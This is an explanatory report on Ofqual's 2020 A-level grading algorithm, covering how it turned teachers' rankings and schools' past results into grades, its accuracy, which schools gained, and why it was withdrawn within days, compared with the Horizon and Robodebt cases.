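# The 2020 English exam grading algorithm and why it lost its authority within days

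## The exam grades of 2020 and what it means to defer to a computer's output

A levels are the exams that students in England take at about 18, and universities choose their students largely by the results. In the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, the government cancelled all school exams for the summer of 2020. On 13 August the exam boards instead issued grades that a statistical model had calculated, mainly from each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of that year's students. Four days later the regulator that had designed the model, the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation (Ofqual), abandoned it. Taylor (2020) announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that students would receive the grade their school had estimated for them, or the calculated grade if that was higher.

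Other public bodies have stood by a computer's results for far longer. For about 20 years the British Post Office treated the figures in its Horizon accounting software as proof that the people running its branches owed it money. For more than three years, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded that people repay welfare benefits because of a calculation that was wrong for many of them. Comparing the three cases raises the question of why the exam grades lost their authority in days while the other two outputs kept theirs for years.

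The grading model gave each student a letter grade in each subject. Ofqual designed it, and the exam boards ran it and issued the results. Nearly four in ten grades were lower than the school's estimate, and students whose grades didn't meet the conditions of a university offer could lose their place.

Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied, kept the accounts of each Post Office branch. When its records showed more cash than the branch actually held, the Post Office called the difference a shortfall and held the subpostmaster (the self-employed person who ran the branch) liable for it. Many subpostmasters made up the money from their savings. Courts wrongfully convicted hundreds of them of stealing between 1999 and 2015, according to LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The public inquiry put the number of prosecutions at about 1,000, according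 to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian Department of Human Services took a benefit claimant's yearly income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging. Entitlement depended on what the claimant had earned in each fortnight, so averaging could give a false figure for anyone with irregular work. If the averaged income exceeded what the claimant had reported, the department asked for an explanation. If the claimant did not reply or could not document the explanation, the department raised a debt and set about recovering it.

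### What an A-level grade decides

Pupils in England usually take eight to ten subjects at GCSE, the exams that end compulsory courses at about 16, and are graded from 9 (the highest) to 1, according to an Oxford University Press guide. Those who continue to A levels normally need at least five GCSEs at grade 4 or better, and at least a 6 in the subjects they want to pursue, according to *A levels* by UCAS, the national university application service. They then study about three subjects for two years.

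Students' grades depend almost entirely on the exams at the end of the course. In *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, Oldroyd (2025) told the public inquiry into the pandemic that reforms from 2015 onwards replaced modular courses with courses that lead to a final exam. Some students in 2020 had finished pieces of coursework, but most had no earlier exam marks that could stand in for the missing exams.

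Four exam boards set and mark the exams in a normal year, and Ofqual regulates the boards. Ofqual answers to Parliament, not to ministers, though the education secretary can direct it to have regard to a government policy, a power rarely used before the pandemic. A student who disputes a grade in a normal year can ask the board to look again at the script. The marker may have made a mistake, but the student and the board can both examine the same work.

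Universities choose between applicants before their A-level grades are known. A student applies for up to five courses during the final school year, and admissions staff judge the application on GCSE results, a reference, and the A-level grades that the school predicts. Most successful applicants receive a conditional offer. UCAS's *How do unis make their decisions?* gives the example of AAB at A level, with the A in chemistry. The student then keeps a firm choice and an insurance choice, which usually has lower conditions and serves as a backup, as Aberystwyth University's *How to Make a Firm and Insurance Choice* describes. The grades released on results day in August determine whether the student has met the conditions of either offer. Students who have missed both can look for a vacant place through a system called Clearing, which the University of Leicester's *Parents, carers and families*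 briefly defines. Courses begin a few weeks later, so there is little time to dispute a grade. For a student holding an offer of AAB, getting a C instead of a B in one subject can determine where, or whether, they study for the next three years.

### The decision to cancel

Neither the Department for Education (DfE) nor Ofqual had a plan for losing a whole season of exams. Their contingency plans covered smaller problems, such as a sick candidate, a flooded school or a leaked paper. According to Oldroyd, DfE officials gave the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, three options on 16 March 2020. The government could run the exams on time, move them to September, or cancel them and award grades from teachers' assessments after some form of moderation. The health department favoured September if schools had to close. DfE officials thought a September sitting would be unfair to disadvantaged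 students after months of learning at home, and would delay entry to universities, colleges and jobs. They recommended continuing to plan for exams in May and June. Taylor told MPs in September 2020, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, that Ofqual had also preferred exams, with candidates sitting at a safe distance from one another.

The advice lasted two days. On the morning of 18 March ministers agreed to close schools to everyone except vulnerable children and the children of key workers. Officials in both bodies doubted that exams could go ahead if schools closed, since about a million students would have to travel to sit them, probably at the height of the outbreak. Head teachers, unions and parents were pressing for an answer. At some point between 11.48 am and 2.35 pm the government decided to cancel exams. DfE officials had not recommended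 this, and when the department later searched its files it found no document explaining exactly how the decision was made. The government's emergency committee formally agreed to the cancellation at 4 pm, and Williamson announced it about an hour later.

That left roughly 719,000 A-level certificates and 5.2 million GCSE certificates to award without exams. Williamson told Parliament on 23 March that each student would receive a calculated grade combining teachers' judgements with other data, such as the student's earlier results. For every subject, schools and colleges, which the exam system calls centres, therefore supplied a rank order of the students and a centre assessment grade for each one, meaning the grade the student would most likely have achieved if teaching and exams had gone ahead. Ofqual wanted both because, as it explained in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension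 awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers rank students more reliably than they predict their grades, and their predictions tend to be generous.

### Authority, and how to recognise it

A computer's output takes effect only when people act on it. When Horizon showed a shortfall, somebody at the Post Office still had to write the letter demanding the money. The authority of an automated output is the degree to which an institution acts on it and leaves the person affected to prove it wrong. An outsider can look for three signs of this authority.

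One sign that an institution is deferring to a computer's output is that it acts on the output without other evidence. A shortfall on a Horizon screen might have come from theft, a keying mistake or a bug, and the Post Office often demanded repayment without establishing which. Robodebt raised debts without payslips or employers' records for the fortnights they covered. The exam grades fit less neatly, because the calculation used teachers' rankings. The day before results came out, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) said that every grade rested on teachers' judgements, either alone or combined with statistics. That was fair as far as it went, but in larger classes the number of students who could get each grade depended mainly on the school's results in earlier years, and nobody compared a student's grade with their own work before the boards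 issued it.

Another sign is that the burden of proof falls on the person affected. Robodebt claimants had to find payslips that might be several years old. Subpostmasters had to show a fault in software they could not inspect, and the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them from doing so, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Students had narrower grounds for a challenge. Williamson's direction to Ofqual of 31 March 2020 asked for an appeals process that checked whether the boards had used the right data and applied the method correctly. Under Ofqual's proposals, schools had to raise the matter on a student's behalf. On those terms, a student who would have done better in the exam than the calculated grade had no grounds for appeal, and no exam script to offer as evidence.

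The remaining sign of authority is that officials defend the output when someone challenges it. RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* reported the public inquiry's July 2025 conclusion that Post Office managers "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" while prosecuting subpostmasters. In its statement of 12 August 2020, Ofqual called its approach the fairest in the circumstances. Officials may believe what they say, and may even be right, but their defence is a sign of authority because a complaint from outside does not lead them to reopen the result.

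Authority in this sense is different from accuracy. The High Court found that Horizon was "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010 and only slightly more so over the next five years, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), yet the Post Office kept enforcing its figures for most of that time. The exam model had to be withdrawn even though, as Taylor told MPs, it was working exactly as Ofqual had intended. He was defending his organisation's work, and a model can work as intended and still give many students the wrong grade. Still, the two cases show that the number of errors alone is not enough to work out how long an institution obeyed the output.

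### How long each output lasted

Authority can decline gradually, so a comparison needs a fixed start and end. The period measured here runs from the date the institution first issues outputs to the people they concern until the date the issuer or a court stops treating those outputs as valid. Other end points are possible but less useful. If the period ended when the last victim received compensation, for example, the Horizon case would still have no end date, since LBC reported in 2026 that a parliamentary committee was pressing ministers to settle the outstanding claims.

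| Output | First issued | No longer treated as valid | Who ended it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated A-level grades, England | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | Ofqual | 4 days |
| Horizon shortfalls, UK | 1999 | 16 December 2019 | High Court | about 20 years |
| Robodebt debts, Australia | mid-2016 | November 2019 | the government, then the Federal Court | a little over 3 years |

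After 17 August, students kept calculated grades that were higher than their school's estimate, but the model could no longer lower a grade below that estimate. GCSE results came out on 20 August, after the policy changed, so the model could never lower a grade on a GCSE certificate.

The end date for Horizon is the day the High Court handed down *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the judgment on the software's reliability in a group action by subpostmasters. The court mostly criticised older versions of the system. In *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), the Post Office's side took some comfort from the judge's view that the current version was "relatively robust" and conceded defeat on virtually every other point. Someone who cared only about criminal cases might instead choose 2015, the year of the last wrongful convictions, which would give a period of 16 years.

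This comparison dates Robodebt from the start of its automated online system. Counting from an earlier pilot in 2015, which also used averaging, would add about a year. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, and later that month the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that one such debt was invalid. Whichever of these dates is used, the order of the three cases stays the same and the exam grades remain by far the shortest case.

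### Four possible explanations

Four conditions distinguish the exam case from the others and might explain the gap. Their effects are hard to separate because the exam grades appear at first to have met all four, and three cases are too few to show which condition was responsible. Each condition therefore has to be tested against the details of what people knew and did at the time, and then against other cases.

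The first claim is that an institution gives way sooner when the output hurts people whom the public tends to believe and who have others to speak for them. A-level students had parents, teachers and, through them, MPs. The Post Office was accusing subpostmasters of dishonesty, which made them less credible when they defended themselves, and Robodebt affected people who had claimed benefits. But subpostmasters were often well regarded in their villages and towns, so if community standing matters, their long wait still needs explaining.

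Visibility may matter more, with authority failing when enough people can see the errors and compare them. Students across the country opened their results on the same morning, and many could compare the grade with the one their teachers had expected, whereas a subpostmaster looked at a shortfall alone in one branch. But Computer Weekly first published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, ten years before the High Court's judgment. Either that sort of publicity is too weak to undermine a computer's authority, or something else has to accompany it.

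The exam model also did its harm faster, in a single morning, with university places filling over the following days, while Horizon's harm came branch by branch over many years. Slow harm also makes it harder to back down. Ofqual already had a substitute for nearly every calculated grade, the school's estimate. The Post Office would have had to return money and admit that people had gone to prison on bad evidence, which became harder with each prosecution. If the difficulty of reversal is what matters, an output that did its harm quickly but had no ready substitute should have lasted longer than the exam grades did.

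Political exposure is the last of the four. Williamson had ordered the replacement for exams, announced it himself and had to answer for it in the Commons. Ministers were further removed from Horizon, which a private supplier provided to the Post Office, a state-owned company that ran its own prosecutions. The claim is that a computer's output loses its authority sooner when defending it does political damage to a particular minister. Robodebt is hard to reconcile with this, since it was the government's own policy and ministers defended it in public for years. A minister who is closely identified with a system may have more reason to abandon it or more reason to keep defending it, and the claim is useful only if the record shows what decides between the two.

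## How the model turned teachers' rankings into grades

Ofqual's Direct Centre Performance (DCP) model predicted how many of the 2020 students in each subject at each school would get each grade, then gave out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Ofqual explained the procedure in chapter 8 of *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. Every exam board had to use the model because Ofqual had written it into its binding rules, *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020).

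### What the designers wanted

Ofqual wanted a grade to mean the same at every school and from year to year. Teachers' estimates put both at risk. According to the research Ofqual reviewed, such estimates are right about half the time, too high about a third of the time and too low about a sixth of the time. The grades that schools submitted in June 2020 would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed afterwards said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day.

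Some schools graded more generously than others, because schools had closed before anyone could train teachers to a common standard. This unevenness is the better argument for standardisation. If every school had been equally optimistic, universities could have allowed for it. But if one school graded cautiously and its neighbour did not, a student at the cautious school could lose a university place to an equally good student next door. *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), dated 27 July, told head teachers that every school should expect some of its grades to change for this reason.

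The first of Ofqual's five formal aims was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. Ofqual also wanted to treat as many students as possible in the same way, to avoid favouring or penalising any social group, and to use a method that the boards could run on time and, if possible, explain easily. It expected these aims to conflict. Ofqual accepted that grading a student too low would do more damage than grading one too high, but it decided against generous grades for everyone, partly out of fairness to the students of 2019 and 2021, who would compete for the same places and jobs, and partly because Williamson had told it to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years.

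Ofqual could have started from the teachers' grades and changed them only where the statistics gave good reason to. This would have changed fewer students' grades, but Ofqual rejected the idea because schools that graded generously would have kept part of their advantage and national results would still have risen sharply. Instead, it used the statistics to set how many of each grade a school received, and used teachers' rankings only to decide which students received them.

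### The information that went in

Ofqual preferred teachers' rankings to their grades because recent studies had found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between the grades teachers forecast and the grades students later got, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. Ofqual took this as evidence that teachers could rank a class correctly even when their grades were too high. This evidence is weaker if the studies pooled students from many schools, as seems likely, because part of the correlation would then come from differences between schools rather than from teachers' skill at ranking a single class.

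Each school ranked all its students in a subject in one list, even if they were in different classes or preparing for different boards' exams. Teachers ranked students within each grade and the boards joined the lists, so a student with a B from their teachers always ranked above a student with a C. Ofqual promised not to change the order.

For A levels, the model used each school's results from 2017, 2018 and 2019. For GCSEs, which had recently moved to a new grading scale, it used one or two years. Ofqual announced these periods in May, before it had chosen a model, so that teachers would know which results counted while they were deciding on grades. It chose not to project a school's upward or downward trend into 2020. It had found that only 0.8% of schools improved their GCSE results by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016, and concluded that trends were too unreliable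 to extend. A school that was improving therefore received grades typical of its recent past.

The model also used prior attainment, which was the average GCSE grade for A-level students and the score in national tests at the end of primary school for GCSE students. It used this only to compare the 2020 group with earlier groups at the same school, not to set any individual's grade directly.

### From a school's past to this year's grades

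The boards first pooled a school's results in the subject over the three years and calculated the percentage of students who had achieved each grade or better. All percentages in the model are cumulative in this way, so the figure for a B includes students with an A or an A*.

The boards next estimated whether the school's 2020 students were stronger or weaker than its earlier ones. They sorted A-level students across the country into ten bands by average GCSE grade and counted the grades that earlier students in each band had got in the subject. In Ofqual's illustrative table, 36.1% of students in the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth band. The boards used these national rates to predict what a typical school would have achieved with the school's earlier students and with its 2020 students. The difference between the two predictions was the adjustment for prior attainment.

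Some students had no usable GCSE record, for example because they were older than 18. If many records were missing, the comparison would rest on only part of the class, so the model scaled the adjustment down. The resulting formula for the predicted share of each grade was:

*P*ₖⱼ = *c*ₖⱼ + *r*ⱼ (*q*ₖⱼ − *p*ₖⱼ)

- *P*ₖⱼ is the predicted share of this year's students at school *j* who get grade *k* or better in the subject.
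- *c*ₖⱼ is the share of the school's past students who got grade *k* or better.
- *p*ₖⱼ is the share of those past students who would have got grade *k* or better if they had done as well as students nationally with similar GCSEs.
- *q*ₖⱼ is the same expected share for this year's students.
- *r*ⱼ is the match rate, meaning the proportion of students with a usable record of prior attainment. The boards worked it out separately for past students and for this year's students and took the lower figure.

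Ofqual first writes the equation as a weighted average of the school's past results with and without the adjustment, which simplifies to the line above. If this year's students have the same GCSE profile as earlier ones, *q* equals *p* and the prediction is the school's past record. The prediction is also the past record if the boards cannot match any students, because *r* is then zero. If a school's students usually do better than their GCSEs would suggest, that advantage carries over into the prediction, because the model adjusts past results only for the change from *p* to *q*.

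Ofqual worked through the sums for an illustrative school with 35 students in the subject. In the past, 42.7% of the school's students had got a B or better. The expected share based on GCSEs rose from 38.3% for earlier students to 43.7% for this year's, and the match rate was 0.89. The prediction for a B or better was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%. (Ofqual's figures contain small slips, such as giving the school 89 past students in one step and 91 in another, but correcting them does not change any student's grade.)

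To turn percentages into grades, the boards applied the school's ranking to the prediction. A student ranked *ρ* in a class of *n* received the highest grade *k* for which (*ρ* − 0.5) / *n* was no greater than *P*ₖⱼ. In effect, this rounds to the nearest whole student. At Ofqual's example school, 47.5% of 35 students is 16.6, so the top 17 got a B or better. The school received three A*s, five As, nine Bs, eleven Cs, four Ds, two Es and one U (ungraded, a fail). The student ranked 35th failed because four of the school's 89 past students had failed.

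In a class of this size, the teacher's ranking affected the result but the teacher's grade did not. If the school had submitted every grade one step higher or lower and kept the students in the same order, the model would have produced the same results. The *Letter to Heads of Centre* referred to "adjustments" to schools' grades, which suggests that the boards moved the teacher's grade up or down, but the calculation for large classes did not use that grade.

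Ofqual made a narrow exception for private candidates, who enter for an exam through a school without being taught there in the usual way. It worried that schools might rank these students low to protect their own, so it left them out of the calculation and added them back to the ranking afterwards. A private candidate ranked between two students with Cs got a C. If the students on either side had different grades, the private candidate got the teachers' grade, limited to the range between those two grades.

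### The national grade boundaries

The grades were still provisional. Nationally, they might have been slightly too generous or too harsh in a subject, so Ofqual compared the national total for each grade with a prediction based on students' prior attainment. Ofqual makes such predictions in normal years too, to help senior examiners choose the minimum mark for each grade.

In 2020 there were no marks, so the model made some up. It gave each grade a range of 100 marks, with E starting at 100, A at 500 and A* at 600, and placed every student somewhere within the range for their provisional grade:

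mark = 100 × [ *k* + (*P*ₖⱼ − (*ρ* − 0.5) / *n*) / (*P*ₖⱼ − *P*₍ₖ₊₁₎ⱼ) ]

Here *k* is the provisional grade as a number, from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*, and *P*₍ₖ₊₁₎ⱼ is the predicted share for the next grade up. The fraction is close to 1 for a student who only just missed the next grade up and close to 0 for one who only just reached the provisional grade. The marks therefore put students from different schools in a single ranking for moving up or down a grade.

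The four boards then pooled the marks of all students who had a record of prior attainment and moved each boundary to the point where the results came closest to the national prediction. If the boundary for an A fell from 500 to 495, every student in the subject with a mark between 495 and 500 went up from a B to an A. Students without such a record did not affect the boundaries, but the boundaries applied to them too. In a normal year, examiners look at scripts near a proposed boundary to check that the work deserves the grade, but in 2020 there were no scripts.

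Ofqual made the national prediction slightly lenient in two ways. It used earlier students' final grades, after reviews of marking and appeals, which mostly raise grades, and it assumed that nobody would have missed a paper. Ofqual judged that reviews and appeals generally made a difference of no more than about 1%, so this leniency could not make up for a harsh prediction at a particular school.

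### A class of 20

An example with invented numbers shows how the procedure could affect two students. A school enters 20 students for an A level. Over the previous three years it entered 60, who got nine As, eighteen Bs, eighteen Cs, eight Ds, five Es and two Us. None got an A*. This year's class has slightly better GCSE results than earlier classes, and the match rate is 0.9. The teachers predict an A* for the student they rank first and a D, which is a pass, for the student they rank last.

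| Grade or better | Past results (*c*) | Expected from past students' GCSEs (*p*) | Expected from this year's GCSEs (*q*) | Prediction (*P*) | Ranks given this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.9% | none |
| A | 15.0% | 14.0% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 1–4 |
| B | 45.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 48.6% | 5–10 |
| C | 75.0% | 69.0% | 73.0% | 78.6% | 11–16 |
| D | 88.3% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 90.1% | 17–18 |
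| E | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.1% | 19 |
| U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 |

The top-ranked student gets an A rather than an A* because the model predicts that only 0.9% of the class will get an A*. In a class of 20, that is 0.18 of a student, and an A* requires at least half a student. The top-ranked student has an artificial mark of about 590 and would get an A* only if the national boundary fell by ten marks. The fourth-ranked student has a mark of 501 and would drop to a B if the A boundary rose by two marks.

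This student's own GCSEs could have helped, but at the national rates in Ofqual's illustrative table, a student in the top GCSE band adds at most 0.36 of an A* to the prediction for the whole class, and the model required half. For the student to get an A*, classmates also had to be stronger than earlier students, or more than half of top-band students had to usually get an A* in that subject. An outlier (a student far stronger than the school's past results would suggest) could therefore have excellent GCSEs, the top rank and an A* from the teachers, and still get an A.

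The model predicts that 2.9% of the class will get a U. That is 0.58 of a student, which rounds up to one, so the bottom-ranked student fails. Two of the 60 earlier students failed. If one of them had got an E instead, the figure would have been about 0.24 and this year's bottom-ranked student would have got an E. The fail therefore depends on how someone else did in an exam in 2017, 2018 or 2019. In a school with steady numbers and no change in prior attainment, two fails in three years were enough to fail this year's last-ranked student. One fail was enough if this year's class was more than half the size of the previous three years' classes combined.

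### Small classes

A school with a handful of students in a subject has too few past results to predict much. In such cases Ofqual let the teachers' grades count for more, or decide the matter alone. It did not go by the size of the current class, though. It used the harmonic mean of this year's entry, *n*, and the total entry over the past years in the data, *N*:

*H* = 2 × *n* × *N* / (*n* + *N*)

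The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays closer to the smaller of two numbers, so *H* was low if either the current class or the past record was small. If *H* was below 5, the model used the teachers' grades alone. If *H* was above 15, it ignored them. Between 5 and 15 it blended the two, and the weight on the teachers' grades fell in a straight line from 100% to zero:

new prediction = *w* × *f*ₖⱼ + (1 − *w*) × *P*ₖⱼ, where *w* = (15 − *H*) / 10

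In this formula, *f*ₖⱼ is the share of the class that teachers graded *k* or better. A school with no past students in the subject had an *H* of zero, so its students received their teachers' grades.

Ofqual's summary of *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* describes the rule as covering "fewer than 15 students when looking across the current entry and the historical data". At a school that entered the same number of A-level students every year, the past total was three times the class size and *H* was one and a half times the class size. A steady class of 10 therefore had an *H* of 15, and the teachers' grades had no effect on its results, although the summary could easily be read as covering any class of fewer than 15.

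Now suppose the student whose teachers gave them an A* is in a class of five, at a school that enters five students every year and has had no A* in its last 15 results. *H* is 7.5, so the teachers' grades have a weight of 75%. One A* in a class of five is 20%, and 75% of that is 15%, or 0.75 of a student. This rounds up to one, so the student gets the A*. The table shows what grade the same student would get with other class sizes, again the same every year, assuming that the statistics predict no A* and the national boundary stays where it is.

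| Students every year | *H* | Weight on teachers' grades | Grade of the top-ranked student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 100% | A* |
| 5 | 7.5 | 75% | A* |
| 6 | 9 | 60% | A* |
| 7 | 10.5 | 45% | A |
| 10 | 15 | 0% | A |
| 20 | 30 | 0% | A |

The top student's A* therefore depends on whether six or seven students take the subject. The last-ranked student is also better off in the class of five. Even if the school's past results include a fail, the model gives most of the weight to the teachers' D, and the predicted share of fails is far too small to round up to a whole student.

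Ofqual considered a smoother formula that moved the weight gradually towards the statistics as classes grew, but it would have left teachers with some influence even in large classes, where Ofqual wanted them to have none. Ending their influence at a single class size would have treated two nearly identical classes very differently. Ofqual avoided both problems by reducing teachers' influence in a straight line between class sizes of 5 and 15.

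The two limits were a compromise. Higher limits would have protected more students from predictions based on thin evidence, but would also have let more of the teachers' optimism into the results. Ofqual simulated different limits on 2019 data, assuming that teachers would grade 30% of students one grade too high. With limits of 1 and 10, the share of A-level grades at A or above was 0.43 percentage points higher than predicted. With 5 and 15 the excess was 0.89 points, and with 10 and 20 it was 1.51. The effect was much larger in subjects that schools teach in very small groups. Under the limits Ofqual chose, the simulated share of A* grades was 12.8 points too high in classical Greek and 5.9 points too high in German.

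Ofqual could have offset this rise by lowering grades in larger classes, so that each subject still matched its national prediction. It refused because this would have penalised students in larger classes for generosity towards others, and it accepted higher national results instead. Small classes were much more common at A level than at GCSE. In the 2019 data, 18.5% of A-level entries came from schools where *H* was 15 or less, compared with 0.8% of entries in the GCSE subjects that had been reformed first. Schools that taught A levels in small groups therefore benefited much more from their teachers' optimism than large sixth forms and colleges did.

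### The models that Ofqual rejected

Ofqual considered adjusting grades at the level of the country, the student, or the school. Lowering every school's grades by the same amount would have made national results look normal, but the most optimistic schools would have kept their lead over the cautious ones. Ofqual could also have adjusted each student's grades by assuming that every school adds the same value to its students' GCSE results, but this would have ignored real differences between schools.

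Predicting each student's grade from their own earlier results would have meant that the grade didn't depend on how previous students at the school had done, but Ofqual found the evidence too weak. The correlation between prior attainment and A-level results is between 0.57 and 0.71, which is useful for a group but leaves wide room for error with one person. Such a method would also have overridden the teachers' rankings. Ofqual thought it might look like profiling, since it would make decisions about individuals from historical data alone. A student with a C could object that the chosen method also relied on historical data, some of it about other people.

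That left methods that predict each school's spread of grades and then use the ranking to fill it. Ofqual tested eleven versions. Five predicted students' marks from their prior attainment, allowing for differences between schools, and then reassigned those marks within each school according to the ranking. Because boards use different mark scales and move their boundaries every year, these versions first had to convert all past marks to a common scale of 1,000. Another three predicted each student's chance of getting each grade and added up the chances for each school. The last three were forms of DCP, which started directly from the school's past grades. Only one of the eleven used teachers' grades in predicting a school's spread, and only to fill gaps in the records of prior attainment.

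Ofqual and the boards compared the versions by using each one to predict the 2019 results from earlier years' data and checking how often the predicted grade was exactly right. They ran the full comparison on four A levels (biology, French, drama and religious studies) and four GCSEs (English language, mathematics, history and music). Teachers had not ranked the 2019 students, so the testers ranked them by their actual exam marks. The three DCP versions were the most consistent. One mark-based version and one grade-based version came close, but the results showed no large gain in accuracy from the more elaborate statistics. Another grade-based version could not produce a stable answer for the GCSEs.

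DCP was also easier to run than a regression. The boards had to apply the method to up to 157 qualifications in a few weeks. A regression would have needed a separate model for each subject, and the boards would have had to share the estimates and check that they had all applied them the same way. DCP needed only tables and arithmetic. Ofqual also considered it the most intuitive approach, which suited the aim of using a method that was easy to explain.

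Ofqual's final choice was between the standard DCP model and a modified form that relied less on a school's past results when there were few of them. It checked whether each model's errors were related to the mix of students at a school, such as the proportion of girls or of pupils with special educational needs. These relationships were small for both models and usually smaller for the standard one, so Ofqual chose that. The tests did not include the small-class rule, so the model Ofqual tested differed slightly from the one the boards ran in August.

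## How accurate the model was and whose grades it lowered

Nobody can know how many of the model's grades were wrong in August 2020, because the students never sat the exams. The closest check is Ofqual's trial of the model on the 2019 results, which compared its grades with real ones. The 2020 figures show how far the model's grades fell below the teachers' estimates, and at which schools, but not whether the model or the teachers were more accurate.

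### The trial on the 2019 results

*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* reports the share of students whose grade in the trial was exactly right and the share whose grade was right or one grade out.

The model looked more accurate on the second measure, the share of students whose predicted grade was within one grade of their actual grade. That share was above 90% in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, excluding schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject. At GCSE, it was above 90% in 12 of 22 subjects and at least 99% in English language, English literature and maths. Ofqual attributed the weaker GCSE results mainly to the longer grade scale, which has more boundaries and so more chances to predict the wrong grade.

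A tolerance of one grade is wide when there are only seven possible results. In 2019 about 68% of A-level grades were an A, a B or a C, so giving every student in England a B would have been accurate to within one grade about two-thirds of the time. The tolerance also hides the errors that matter most to students, because a C counts as accurate even for someone who would have earned the B they needed for university.

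Ofqual's charts of how often the model predicted the exact grade stop at 80%, which implies that at least one student in five got the wrong grade even in the subjects where it worked best, at A-level or GCSE. In the two subjects that Ofqual broke down by size of entry, A-level biology and GCSE English language, accuracy was generally lower at schools that entered fewer students.

The trial also ranked students by their exam marks, which nobody could do in 2020. That ranking was bound to be right because the same marks decided the grades, so if the model predicted the correct number of As for a school, every A went to the correct student. Teachers in the spring of 2020 could not know who would have panicked in the exam hall or been lucky with the questions, so even a careful ranking would have put some students in the wrong order. The trial therefore measured the model's errors about schools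 but not teachers' errors in ranking students within a school. Ofqual conceded this in passing, saying that its comparison held "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct".

Other features of the trial made the model look less accurate than it was. The trial left out the small-class rule, and for most GCSE subjects it used only one year of past results, which Ofqual thought lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Nobody could measure the ranking errors, because there were no 2020 exam marks to compare the rankings with.

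### The comparison with exam marking

Ofqual argued that the model was about as reliable as ordinary marking. In a study published in 2018, it had estimated how often an examiner's marks lead to the same grade as the senior examiner's would have. In some subjects, examiners quite often disagree by enough to change the grade. The range of these figures across subjects was similar to the range of exact matches in the trial.

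Comparing the model's errors with disagreements between examiners is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that exams measure students perfectly, but it is a weak defence of the 2020 grades. When two examiners disagree, both have read the student's answers, and the student can ask for another reading. In 2020 there were no exam answers to read. The comparison also leaves out part of the error. A calculated grade could be wrong because the model's prediction for the school was wrong or because teachers ranked the students in the wrong order, and the trial tested only the model's part.

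### How many grades fell

The boards calculated 718,276 A-level grades in England. The comparison below with the schools' centre assessment grades (CAGs) is approximate because Ofqual published rounded percentages.

| Calculated grade compared with the CAG | Share of grades | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more grades lower | 0.2% | 1,400 |
| Two grades lower | 3.3% | 23,700 |
| One grade lower | 35.6% | 255,700 |
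| The same | 58.7% | 421,600 |
| One grade higher | 2.2% | 15,800 |
| Two or more grades higher | under 0.2% | under 1,500 |

About 281,000 grades, or 39.1%, were below the school's estimate. In its summary, Ofqual instead stressed that 96.4% of grades were the same as the estimate or within one grade of it. That 96.4% includes most of the lowered grades. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because it compares the grades with teachers' estimates rather than with what students would have achieved.

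National results still went up. The share of grades at A or above was 27.6%, compared with 25.2% in 2019, and the schools' estimates would have made it 37.7%. The cuts were largest at grades A, B and C, where teachers had been most generous. Ofqual suspected this was partly because universities often ask for these grades.

### Which schools gained

The rise in top grades was uneven. The table covers only schools and colleges that had A-level entries in all three years.

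| Type of school or college | A or above, 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Change from 2019 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Other, including free schools and tutorial colleges | 23.6% | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 |
| Comprehensive | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside local authority control) | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
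| Selective state school | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth form and further education colleges | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

The small-class rule explains much of this pattern, because it let the teachers' generous grades stand. Entries were so small that the boards used the teachers' grades alone at 72.4% of schools in Latin and just under 70% in German and music, but at only 9.1% in maths and 8.1% in biology. The share of As and A*s rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and 13.3 in German, but by only 0.8 in maths and 0.2 in sociology. The schools with very small entries were often independent, as Shaw and Nisbet point out in Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2021). A sixth form college with 80 students in a subject did not benefit from the rule.

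The rule did not mention independent schools, and a small rural comprehensive could benefit from it too. Independent schools were also not ahead on every measure. The share of grades at C or above rose by 2.5 percentage points at comprehensives and 2.3 at independent schools. Relative to 2019, the share of top grades rose by about a tenth in both groups. Colleges did badly on all these measures. Their share of top grades rose by only about a seventieth relative to 2019 and was still lower than in 2018, while every other group except the selective schools had passed its 2018 level.

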